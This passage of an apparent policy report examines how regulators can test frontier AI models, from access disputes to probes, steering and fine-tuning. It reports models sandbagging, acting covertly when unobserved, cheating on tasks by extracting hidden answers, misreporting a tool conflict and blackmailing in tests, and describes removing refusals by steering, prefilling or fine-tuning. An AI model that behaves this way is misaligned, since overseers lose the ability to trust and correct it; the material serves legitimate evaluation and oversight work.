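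The centre had also stopped publishing its research on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It has still issued some advice to developers, in the form of ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that it did so with the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency. But such advice can't replace published test results, and if CAISI found that the model in the example could write working exploits, the public might never hear of it.

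Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, and in either case the government could more easily soften an unwelcome finding if CAISI no longer published its results.

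### What AISI has received

AISI, which the UK set up in 2023, routinely tests advanced models before release. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September 2026 that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Microsoft has an agreement with AISI similar to the one it signed with CAISI.

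De Zoete's published remarks cover which models AISI can test, but not how far its staff can look inside them. AISI had probably not had white-box access to a closed model by January 2026, since Charnock and colleagues knew of no such pilot.

Developers can choose to provide more access. In November 2026, OpenAI said it would give four private assessors access to resources such as source code and model checkpoints (saved versions from different points in training), depending on the evaluation. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that one of the four, Goodfire, will analyse models at OpenAI while they are being trained. A government institute could ask for the same access, and OpenAI would find it hard to argue that providing it is impractical.

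### The American request to test first

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of partners. AISI was not among them, and ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of testing before a release. De Zoete wrote that no organisation outside the US had access to the model. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad.

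Later that month, Politico reported an explanation: the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until American agencies had tested them. A senior American official told Politico that the White House wanted time to secure US systems first, and said "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

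A sensible argument for this order of testing is that if a new model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, the government that sees it first can repair its own systems before more people have the model. But that would justify only a short delay, and AISI still had no access to Mythos 5.1 when the model went to American partners. The policy did not always exclude AISI, which had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in the same month.

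The request had no reported legal force. It still left the companies to choose between withholding models from AISI and annoying the White House, according to Politico reporting relayed by the Greek news site Enikos in *ΗΠΑ*. Anthropic had reason to take the request seriously, because the same administration had blocked it earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals.

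On 11 October, The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position and that American developers could again give AISI early access. Reuters asked Trump's representatives and both companies for comment and received no immediate reply, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, citing The Telegraph, says the change followed lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Neither article says whether AISI then received Mythos 5.1.

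A British law compelling access might not have prevented the dispute. Anthropic would have faced a legal duty in the UK while under pressure from its own government, and it could have avoided that duty by not offering the model there. But a law would have given AISI a formal claim to the model and given Anthropic a reason to resist the White House's request.

### Bills that would require access

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want to make participation compulsory in the US. Their bill, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. It would cover AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers would have to take part and, on request, provide whatever the programme needs, which may include:

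- the system's underlying code
- its training data
- its weights
- the interface or other software through which it runs
- detailed information about its training and architecture

The bill does not mention activations, gradients or interpretability tools, but with the weights and code the department could run its own tests of the model's internals, as the Commission could under the EU's rules.

The bill's wording suggests that the department would receive a copy of the weights, since developers would have to "provide" them to the Secretary of Energy, whereas the EU's rules refer to giving access. A copy would let the department test for as long as it liked, without the developer watching. It would also create another place from which someone could steal the model, and the bill sets no security standard for storing it. The bill also has no procedure for a developer to argue that a particular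 request goes too far.

The duty would probably apply before release, because the bill's definition of a developer includes someone who takes steps to start a training run, and nobody could deploy a covered system without complying. "Deploy" means making the system available outside the developer's custody, so a company that hadn't complied could still use the system internally, but it would still owe the department the materials. This would avoid much of the European dispute about whether the law covers models still in testing.

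Under the bill, a developer that refused could not lawfully release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

The programme would have to use attacks at least as strong as those expected in practice, including skilled testers' attempts to get round the model's safeguards. It would give each participant a formal report. It would also have to develop options for government oversight of "superintelligence", including nationalization, which may give developers another reason to oppose the bill. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

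The bill was referred to the Senate commerce committee on the day it was introduced, and the bill tracker wtfvote.us still listed that referral as the latest action in June 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025). Unless Congress passes the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

State laws that require a developer to hire a private auditor would meet a different need. The auditor would examine the developer's work and might see the model, but a government agency would receive at most the auditor's report and could not use the law to put its own questions to the model.

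The federal government could also make testing a condition of buying AI. Axios reported that in May the White House's cyber office was working on a plan to have the Pentagon test models before federal, state or local governments used them. A developer could refuse, but it would lose those customers. This would give the government some leverage without a general duty to provide access, though not over developers with no interest in government contracts.

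### The value and limits of consent

Voluntary testing has so far produced far more than compulsory access, partly because the Commission's enforcement powers are new. A voluntary test can also start without a formal decision, a legal basis or an argument over whether the model is on the market yet. If the testers find halfway through that they need a version with fewer safeguards, they can ask for it.

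Trust may also lead a developer to share information that lawmakers have not thought to require. Its engineers can warn the testers that a particular prompt format works badly, or suggest a better way to connect the model to tools. A company under investigation would be more careful about what its engineers said.

The events of 2026 show how fragile access by agreement is. AISI lost early access to an important model although it had done nothing wrong, and seems to have regained its position through political lobbying. In the US, CAISI kept its agreements but stopped publishing its research, so others lost much of the benefit of its access. An agency that depends on goodwill also has a reason to be gentle with a developer whose next model it hopes to test.

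Better agreements could reduce some of these problems. They could list the operations that the agency may run, guarantee a minimum number of days, require notice before a developer withdraws, and let the agency publish at least the fact that a developer refused. These terms would not force a determined developer to cooperate, but they would make a refusal visible and more damaging to the developer. The government would still need a legal power to compel access for claims like the one in the example, where the developer has the most to lose from an honest test.

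The US government may yet seek one. On 4 October, Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to recommend how to oversee AI. Clayton's stated priority is incident reporting, and the force is considering making it mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). With mandatory reporting, the government would learn of incidents after a model had caused them, but CAISI would not gain the ability to test the model beforehand.

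## Running the regulator's own inference tests

The developer needs to know exactly what the endpoint must do, whether the regulator can compel access or has to ask for it. Public interfaces are made for customers and hide or restrict much of what a tester needs.

### What the endpoint should offer

| Feature | Question it helps answer | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, named model versions | Which model gave this result, and can someone repeat it? | The developer updates the model halfway through, and the score mixes two models |
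| Sampling controls | How often does the model give its less likely answers? | A default setting hides rare answers |
| System prompts the regulator can read and replace | Does the behaviour come from the model or from its instructions? | An instruction to avoid a topic looks like an inability |
| Log-probabilities | How close was the model to answering differently? | The regulator needs thousands of samples to measure one small probability |
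| Raw chain of thought | Did the model try? | Deliberate failure looks like honest failure |
| Editing or prefilling the reasoning | Would the model have acted differently if it had reasoned differently? | The regulator sees what the model wrote and did, but not whether one caused the other |
| Tools and agent scaffolding | What can the model do when it can act and check its own work? | The test measures the model's first guess |
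| Safeguards that switch off separately | What does each safeguard stop? | A good filter looks like a weak model |
| Helpful-only version | What could the model do if it didn't refuse? | Refusals count as failures |
| High rate limits | How rare is the behaviour? | The runs are too few or too short |

A version name should refer to one set of weights and one set of operating settings. This is hard to arrange before release, when the developer is still working on the model. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change significantly during a 20-day evaluation, leaving evaluators testing something too different from what the developer releases. The regulator can repeat some tests on the released version to see whether the results still hold. It also needs a way to check that the endpoint is running the named version.

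The main sampling control is temperature. The software divides every logit by the temperature before computing the probabilities, so a value below 1 makes the most likely tokens even more likely. In the question about the faulty program, "C" had a 2% chance of starting the reply at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the chance falls to about 0.04%, or roughly once in 2,350 attempts. Some public interfaces no longer offer this control. According to the documentation of OpenRouter, a service that provides access to many companies' models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature settings. A tester who changed the temperature and saw no difference could easily misread the result.

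Log-probabilities make many of these attempts unnecessary when the answer is a single letter, because one forward pass gives the small probability directly. But a working exploit may be hundreds of tokens long and can take many forms, so the regulator has to generate whole answers and run them.

The system prompt is a set of instructions the model receives before the conversation starts. A company selling a customer-service assistant might use it to tell the model to avoid security topics. The regulator should test with the developer's prompt to see what customers get, and with its own prompt to see what the model can do.

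Tools matter because a model with a compiler and a debugger can run a faulty program, see where it crashes and correct its first guess about the fault. The developer's own scaffolding is a good starting point. When the private evaluator METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a guide for outside assessors on setting up Codex, its coding software. A regulator could ask for the same guide.

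### Reading and editing the reasoning

Suppose the model answers B instead of C. Its chain of thought might show that it made a mistake while working through the program, or that it found the error on line C and decided to give a wrong answer. Only the second would be sandbagging. OpenAI reports that direct access to the chain of thought let outside assessors identify cases of sandbagging or scheming.

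Customers often can't read a model's chain of thought. Anthropic's API returns Claude's reasoning as encrypted blocks, which customers send back with the next message so that the model keeps its context. But developers can let an evaluator read the reasoning. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought.

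Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's reply and letting the model continue. A regulator could begin the reply with "The memory error is on line", which makes a refusal less likely because the model would have to break off mid-sentence. Anthropic once promoted the technique to customers in *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*. By June 2026, a customer had posted *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable* on a forum, quoting an error message that the model did not support prefilling.

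Anthropic has also made it harder to change a conversation after the model has reasoned about it. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, the API checks whether the system prompt, the tools or any earlier message has changed since the model produced a block of reasoning. If so, accounts opened since 31 August 2026 get an error by default. Anthropic's *Release notes* say that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 apply the check to every account. Customers can avoid the error on Opus 5.5 by removing the reasoning, but the model then works without it. A regulator that wants to keep the reasoning and change one sentence therefore needs a special endpoint.

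An experiment on o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, shows why a regulator might want to do this. The private evaluator Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the passages in which o3 considered whether it was being tested, then measured how often it acted covertly. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that removing this reasoning raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting it lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. The starting rates differ, so each result is comparable only with its own starting rate. In both cases, o3 acted covertly less often when its reasoning included the possibility that it was in a test. A regulator that saw only the 13.2% rate would have found little more than half the rate that appeared when this reasoning was removed.

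Editing the reasoning checks whether mentioning a test changes the model's behaviour. Without it, a regulator could only compare runs in which the model happened to mention a test with runs in which it didn't. The model might mention tests mostly in scenarios that look artificial, and those scenarios might also give it less reason to misbehave. To repeat the experiment, the regulator would stop a run partway, change the reasoning, and have the model continue from the altered text, which isn't possible through a public interface that encrypts the reasoning. The regulator should also delete unrelated passages of similar length to see whether any deletion changes the model's behaviour.

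Editing can't remove a suspicion that never appears in the model's text. To look for one, an evaluator needs probes or steering, which work on the activations.

### Testing with and without safeguards

Developers safeguard a model by training it to refuse harmful requests and by putting filters around it that block certain questions or answers. Turning off the filters leaves the trained refusals in place, and a helpful-only model, which lacks those refusals, may still have filters around it. Casper and colleagues point out that ordinary black-box access does not let an auditor study the filters separately from the rest of the system.

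Suppose the regulator gives four configurations the same 500 exploit-writing tasks and counts the successes:

| | Filters on | Filters off |
|---|---|---|
| Version on sale | 0 | 40 |
| Helpful-only version | 5 | 180 |

The top left result supports a claim that customers can't easily get exploits from the product. The bottom right refutes the developer's claim that the model can't write them. The other two show that the filters alone stop nearly all the exploits and the trained refusals alone stop most of them. Someone who stole the weights would not get the filters, so the regulator would care most about the right-hand column.

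A helpful-only version may have different abilities from the original model because the developer has trained it differently. The regulator can check for this by giving both versions harmless programming tasks. If the helpful-only version does much worse on these, its failures on the exploit tasks are only weak evidence that the original lacks the ability to do them.

The UK's AISI has received this kind of access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, first in ChatGPT Agent and later in GPT-5. OpenAI gave AISI helpful-only versions, prototypes of its safeguards, and the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off particular safeguards when AISI wanted to test part of the system, and built custom configurations in response to AISI's findings. AISI's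 work led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. AISI separately confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had given it "in-depth model access", including non-public tools and details of safeguards.

OpenAI also stopped its systems from banning AISI's accounts. Otherwise AISI might have lost access partway through an attack and missed a weakness that a more patient attacker could find. But bans are also a safeguard. Late in the project, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to get past all the defences, and set off many warnings while developing them. It concluded that OpenAI would probably notice a real attacker doing the same and ban them. A regulator that disables bans should therefore record how many warnings each successful attack set off.

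A test is more dangerous when the model has both hacking tools and its safeguards removed. In August 2026, after incidents in outside tests, OpenAI said it would review how it handles requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. A regulator can expect developers to ask for strong isolation before they agree to provide a model with hacking tools and no safeguards.

### How many runs are enough

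A model that writes no working exploit in 100 runs might still write one in the next 100. If the runs are independent and each has the same probability *p* of producing an exploit, the probability that *n* runs produce none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this probability falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

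The regulator needs 3,000 runs without an exploit to bring the bound down to 0.1%. If the true rate were above 0.1%, 3,000 runs would produce no exploits less than 5% of the time. A single exploit in those runs would raise the bound to about 0.16% and disprove the claim that the model can't write one.

A run in which the model reads code, uses tools and corrects itself might take 200,000 tokens. The times below assume the endpoint processes 5,000 tokens a second in total.

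| Upper bound | Clean runs needed | Total tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 60 million | 3.3 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 600 million | 33 hours |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 6 billion | 14 days |

If each run proceeds at 100 tokens a second, reaching 5,000 tokens a second requires 50 simultaneous runs. With a limit of five, the 33-hour test would take about two weeks. Waiting for tools to finish adds more time, and testing all four combinations of model version and filters takes four times as long.

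Even a 0.1% upper bound on an attack's success rate may be too high. An attacker who can make 1,000 independent attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The regulator therefore has to choose the bound according to how many attempts an attacker could make.

The bound is also weaker when the runs are not independent. Suppose the 3,000 runs consist of 30 tasks with 100 attempts at each. If the model can't solve one of these tasks, a hundredth attempt at it provides very little evidence about other tasks. A common approximate correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of attempts at each task and *ρ* measures how alike those attempts are, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always have the same outcome. With *ρ* at 0.1, the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 275 independent ones, and the bound rises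 to 1.1%. With *ρ* at 1, they are equivalent to only 30, and the bound is about 10%.

The 0.1% bound can still hold for the average success rate on those 30 tasks. The weaker bounds apply when the regulator generalizes to other software that an attacker might choose. If no run produces an exploit, the regulator can't estimate *ρ* from the exploit results, because every attempt had the same outcome. It can estimate *ρ* from partial successes instead, such as how often the model found the flaw but failed to exploit it. Writing more tasks is usually better than repeating a few many times.

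A fault in the test environment, such as a broken compiler, can make every run fail. The regulator then learns no more from 3,000 failures than from one.

### Under-elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. Under-elicitation is when a test fails to bring out an ability the model has. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites Apollo Research's observation that models which fail without tools or scaffolding often succeed when testers elicit their abilities better. The paper argues that a claim about a model's abilities is really a claim about a test configuration if it leaves out how testers elicited those abilities.

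In the example, a weak prompt might ask whether a program "looks safe", while a better one would tell the model to trace how each piece of memory is used and then try to crash the program. Without a way to run code, the model can't detect that its first exploit fails. If the regulator stops every run at 20,000 tokens, a model that needs 150,000 will always fail.

The format of a question can also affect the result. A model might pick the faulty line of code out of four but be unable to find it among 10,000. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) predicts that testers who rely on multiple-choice questions will misjudge dangerous abilities. The paper extrapolates this from tests of other properties, and it calls for direct tests of dangerous capabilities as the most urgent follow-up. A regulator should at least check its multiple-choice results against tasks that require the model to produce a working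 exploit.

The number of attempts also affects the score. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that developers' reports include "pass@5" results, which count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. A model with a 10% chance of solving each task on a single attempt would score about 41% on pass@5 if the attempts are independent. The pass@5 score is more relevant if an attacker can easily tell which attempt worked.

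The regulator can look for under-elicitation in several ways:

- It can increase the token budget and see whether the score keeps rising. If a model solves 2% of tasks with 20,000 tokens, 6% with 50,000 and 14% with 200,000, the regulator hasn't found its limit.
- It can run an older model whose abilities are well known. If that model also scores badly, the test set-up is probably at fault.
- It can include some tasks that the model should certainly be able to solve. Failures on these suggest a bug or a refusal.
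- It can read a sample of failed runs and sort them into wrong answers, refusals, tool errors and runs that ended too early.
- It can compare its scores with the developer's own. A much lower score suggests that the developer knows a better method.

Fine-tuning on similar tasks is a stronger check, where the developer allows it. If a small amount of training produces a large improvement, the model probably had much of the ability already.

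The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice to guard against under-elicitation in their own evaluations. They must at least match the elicitation abilities of people who might misuse the model, and the tools and scaffolding the model is likely to have in use. Their evaluation teams must also have enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that lower the scores. These rules don't cover the Commission's own tests, but they set a sensible minimum for those tests, because a regulator with weaker tools than the attackers it worries about can't learn much about what those attackers could do.

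A government team can also give up too soon. In July 2025, CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, but at first thought the product's other protections would stop attackers from using them. OpenAI reports that after further analysis, the team combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. Although this tested a product's security rather than a model's abilities, stopping at the first failure would have been just as misleading as in an ability test.

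Tests can also overstate a model's abilities. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same scaffolding. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
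|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Running the model more often would not settle how to count a task on which it cheated. The regulator should choose a rule for this before it sees the results, and publish the score under each possible rule if the scores differ widely. In a cyber test, some cheating may be evidence of the ability being tested, since breaking into the scoring system takes skill at finding flaws.

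Better ways to elicit a model's capabilities may appear after the regulator's test. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), treats the result of any single elicitation attempt as a lower bound on what a model can do. The regulator should therefore report the test's date, tools, prompts and token budget, so that others can tell when to repeat it.

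### What inference tests can settle

A working exploit proves that the model can produce one, as long as the regulator has ruled out leaked answers and scoring errors. Inference tests can also show how well the model's safeguards resist a particular set of attacks.

Failures are harder to interpret, but can still be enough for a decision. METR had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's activations or weights, but concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. Because the time-horizon figures were so uncertain, it relied on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR focused on capabilities because it thought the risk of losing control of current models was limited more by what they can do than by their alignment, meaning whether their goals match their developer's. On this view, a regulator can answer many of the most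 urgent questions with inference tests.

Apollo Research takes the stricter position that evaluators must assume that models always know they are being tested, and that this materially affects every black-box result. The o3 experiment makes this a sensible precaution for tests of what a model chooses to do. The argument is less convincing when a model passes a capability test, because a working exploit works whether or not the model knew it was being tested. In capability tests, awareness matters mainly when the model fails, since it may have failed on purpose.

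METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly easy to notice. If later models show less misbehaviour, they may have become better behaved or learned to avoid detection. METR says evaluators can't tell which from a traditional pre-release test, and need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out.

Inference tests can also miss hidden triggers. Suppose a model writes exploits only when the prompt contains a certain rare phrase. The regulator could complete 3,000 clean runs without using that phrase. The 0.1% bound applies only to inputs like the ones the regulator tried, so it wouldn't cover prompts that contain the phrase.

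How much access the regulator needs depends on the model. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access, their lowest level, might suit a minor update or a model with low systemic risk. Suppose the helpful-only version of such a model fails on thousands of varied tasks, its score has stopped rising with more time and better tools, and its reasoning shows real effort. The developer's claim that the model lacks the tested ability is then probably true, and the regulator could reasonably stop there. A hidden ability could do much more harm in a model that is a large step beyond its predecessor, so the regulator has good reason to examine that model's activations as well.

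## Inspecting activations, gradients and weights

If inference tests don't show whether the model in the example lacks the ability or is hiding it, six operations on its internals can help. The table lists them roughly from shallowest to deepest.

| Operation | Question it helps answer | What the developer must expose |
|---|---|---|
| Reading activations | What is the model working with at this point? | The numbers at layers and tokens the regulator chooses |
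| Training a probe | Do the activations differ between faulty and sound programs? | Activations for many labelled inputs |
| Steering | Does that difference affect the answer? | A way to write altered activations back during the forward pass |
| Computing gradients | What does the answer depend on? | A backward pass from an output the regulator chooses |
| Fine-tuning | Does a little training bring the ability out? | Training on the regulator's own data, and private use of the result |
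| Reading the weights | What differs between two versions of the model? | The weights, and the code that uses them |

### Reading activations

A typical language model keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds its result to those numbers. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and they usually look there because it carries each layer's results to later layers. The length of the list is the model's width.

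Developers of closed models seldom publish such dimensions, so the calculations below assume a model with 1 trillion parameters, 120 layers, a width of 16,384 and 2 bytes per stored number. The residual stream for one token takes up 120 × 16,384 × 2 bytes, or about 3.9 MB. For 100,000 tokens it takes up 393 GB, and the 3,000 long runs in the previous section would produce about 2.4 million GB.

The regulator rarely needs all of this. To compare 1,000 programs, it could save one layer's activations at the last token of each, which comes to 33 MB. The endpoint should let the regulator choose the layers and tokens, because the right layer is hard to guess in advance.

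People can't interpret raw activations directly. The logit lens is a quick way to make sense of them. It applies the model's last step, which scores possible next tokens, to an earlier layer. If "C" scores highest at layer 80 but "I" (the start of the refusal) scores higher by layer 110, the model probably found the error before it refused. In *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026) made this technique work on models too large to run on a single accelerator chip.

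### Training a linear probe

A linear probe turns one token's activations at one layer into a probability:

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ)

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a single number. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is high for the faulty programs and low for the sound ones. A simpler method skips most of the training and sets *w* to the average activations for faulty programs minus the average for sound ones.

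For the assumed model, a probe has only 16,385 numbers to fit, so the regulator can train it on an ordinary computer. But if the training set has 1,000 programs, the probe has more numbers to fit than programs to fit them to, and it could almost certainly separate those programs perfectly even with random labels. Only its score on programs it was not trained on counts as evidence.

If the faulty programs in the examples are longer or have fewer comments than the correct ones, the probe may detect length or comments instead of the error. Using pairs of programs that are identical except for the error reduces this problem.

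Probe results can also be wrong. Anthropic built a probe to detect evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview by comparing prompts that mentioned a test with prompts that described the same situation without mentioning one. In its system card, the safety report it publishes with a model, Anthropic called the probe "somewhat noisy" and said that its results correlated only weakly with those of another tool for the same purpose. Anthropic had more confidence in the transcripts that both tools flagged.

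Even an accurate probe produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose the model deliberately gives a wrong answer once in 1,000 times, and a probe catches 90% of these cases but flags 1% of honest answers. Out of 100,000 answers, the probe will flag 90 deliberate failures and 999 honest answers, so about 8% of its warnings are correct. The regulator could use the warnings to decide which transcripts to read, but could not treat them as findings. In 2025, AISI found no fully reliable way to detect deliberate underperformance.

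### Steering

A successful probe leaves open whether the model uses the information. Steering can test this:

*h′* = *h* − α*v*

In the equation *h′* = *h* − α*v*, *h* is the original activations, *v* is a direction in the same space, α sets the strength of the change, and *h′* is what the next layer receives. For example, *v* could be the average difference in activations between prompts the model refuses and prompts it answers. With this *v*, adding α*v* instead of subtracting it pushes the model towards refusing. If *v* has length 1, subtracting α*v* with α = *h* · *v* removes the part of *h* along *v*.

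If the model writes working exploits after the regulator subtracts a refusal direction, it already had the ability. If it still fails, the regulator may have chosen the wrong direction, layer or strength.

Steering can also affect a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested. Anthropic tried this on an early version of Mythos Preview, using pairs of prompts to build three directions: one for recognising a test, one for knowing that someone is monitoring the output, and one for behaving differently when observed. It subtracted each direction at every layer, at a strength of one tenth of the average size of the middle layer's activations. Much higher strengths produced garbled or odd output.

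The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more. Its cooperation with people trying to misuse it increased the most. Deception barely rose, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even when steered, the model misbehaved less than two older Claude models did without steering.

Anthropic also steered with directions unrelated to tests, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving. Steering in any direction can disturb a model, so this comparison was needed to tell whether removing the suspicion had caused the change. The unrelated directions had weaker effects or none distinguishable from chance.

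An AISI team repeated the method on GLM-5, a model with public weights, and got a less reassuring result. Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* reports that directions built from unrelated sentences, such as ones about where a book was placed, changed the model's rate of blackmail as much as the test-related directions did. The article is an AI-generated summary of the team's post, so its details need checking. But the problem it describes is serious for a regulator, which should try many unrelated directions of the same strength before attributing any change to the one it cares about.

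If a developer uses steering to reduce evaluation awareness in its own tests, Apollo Research wants that developer to offer outside evaluators an endpoint that can do the same. This is a modest request because the developer has already built the software.

### Computing gradients

Gradients let the regulator estimate the effects of many small changes at once, whereas steering tests one change at a time. The software runs a forward pass, then works backwards through the layers from a chosen result, such as the log-probability of "C". If *g* is the gradient at some layer and Δ*h* is a small change to the activations there, the log-probability changes by approximately *g* · Δ*h*. One backward pass gives the regulator *g* for every layer and every token.

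The regulator can use these numbers to trace the answer to parts of the model, search for better wordings, and find the layers where steering is most likely to work. The approximation gets worse as the change gets bigger, so the regulator should confirm important results by making the change and running the model again.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic researchers used gradients to investigate an apparent lie by Claude Opus 4.6. Testers at the company had given the model a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculation tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Gradients indicated that it had worked out an answer before it called the tool and then relied more on that answer than on the tool's. Other evidence from the activations suggested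 that it registered the discrepancy only as it gave its answer, so the researchers did not think it had planned to deceive, a question the text alone would not have settled.

To compute gradients, the developer must provide a backward pass, which software for serving customers normally leaves out. The server also has to keep activations from the forward pass that it would otherwise discard. A gradient with respect to every weight contains as many numbers as the model has weights, which take up 2 TB in the example, so the gradient should be used on the server and not sent to the regulator.

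### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is one of the best-supported ways to find hidden abilities. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with public weights, "unlearn" biology knowledge that could help someone cause harm. This produced 65 altered models. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that changed the activations or weights.

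The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice biology questions that some of these models answered correctly. Random guessing would score about 25%.

| Unlearning method | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best internal attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24 | 38 | 71 |
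| Tamper attack resistance | 28 | 29 | 36 |

Fine-tuning the second model brought back nearly all of the knowledge. A regulator limited to prompts would see only the model's score of 28% before fine-tuning, and might conclude that the knowledge was gone. The last method held up better, but it damaged the model so badly that its output was often not fluent.

On 64 of the 65 models, the stronger of two types of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack. AISI staff then tried their own prompt attack, which they kept secret from the rest of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning therefore usually gives a cautious estimate of what a new prompt attack might achieve, which makes it a useful check even on a model that customers can reach only through prompts.

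Relearning the biology during fine-tuning is unlikely to explain most of the effect, because Che and colleagues used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps. With six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. New learning would be a more plausible explanation if a regulator trained a model on thousands of working exploits. The regulator could check by giving the same training to a weaker model known to lack the ability. If that model improves just as much, the examples are probably teaching the skill.

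The experiment has other limits. All 65 models came from one small model, and recalling facts is easier to test than writing an exploit. A much larger model that hides an ability on purpose could respond differently. Regulators can repeat such tests on other models with *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit that collects many of these attacks.

Training needs far more memory than answering questions. With a standard optimiser, the program that decides how far to move each weight, full fine-tuning takes about 16 bytes per parameter:

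| Stored for each parameter | Bytes | Total for 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The weight | 2 | 2 TB |
| Its gradient | 2 | 2 TB |
| A more precise copy of the weight | 4 | 4 TB |
| Two running averages of past gradients | 8 | 8 TB |
| Total | 16 | 16 TB |

Sixteen terabytes fill 200 accelerators with 80 GB of memory each, before counting any activations. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs much less memory. It freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, so a weight matrix *W* becomes *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are thin matrices. A square matrix of width 16,384 has 268 million weights. At a typical inner width of 16, *B* and *A* together have about 524,000, or 0.2% as many. The frozen model still takes up 2 TB, but the gradients and optimiser add little. One of the two types of fine-tuning in the experiment was LoRA, so regulators can start with LoRA and use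 full fine-tuning only if the result is unclear.

The developer must let the regulator train the model on harmful examples, which a service for customers would have good reason to block. It should also let the regulator set the number and size of the training steps, and should delete the altered model afterwards.

### Reading the weights

At 2 bytes each, 1 trillion weights take up 2 TB. Holding them requires 25 accelerators with 80 GB of memory each, and running the model requires more because its activations also need memory. Developers can shrink the weights by storing them less precisely, but the regulator should then test the compressed version that customers use, or check that compression doesn't change the regulator's results.

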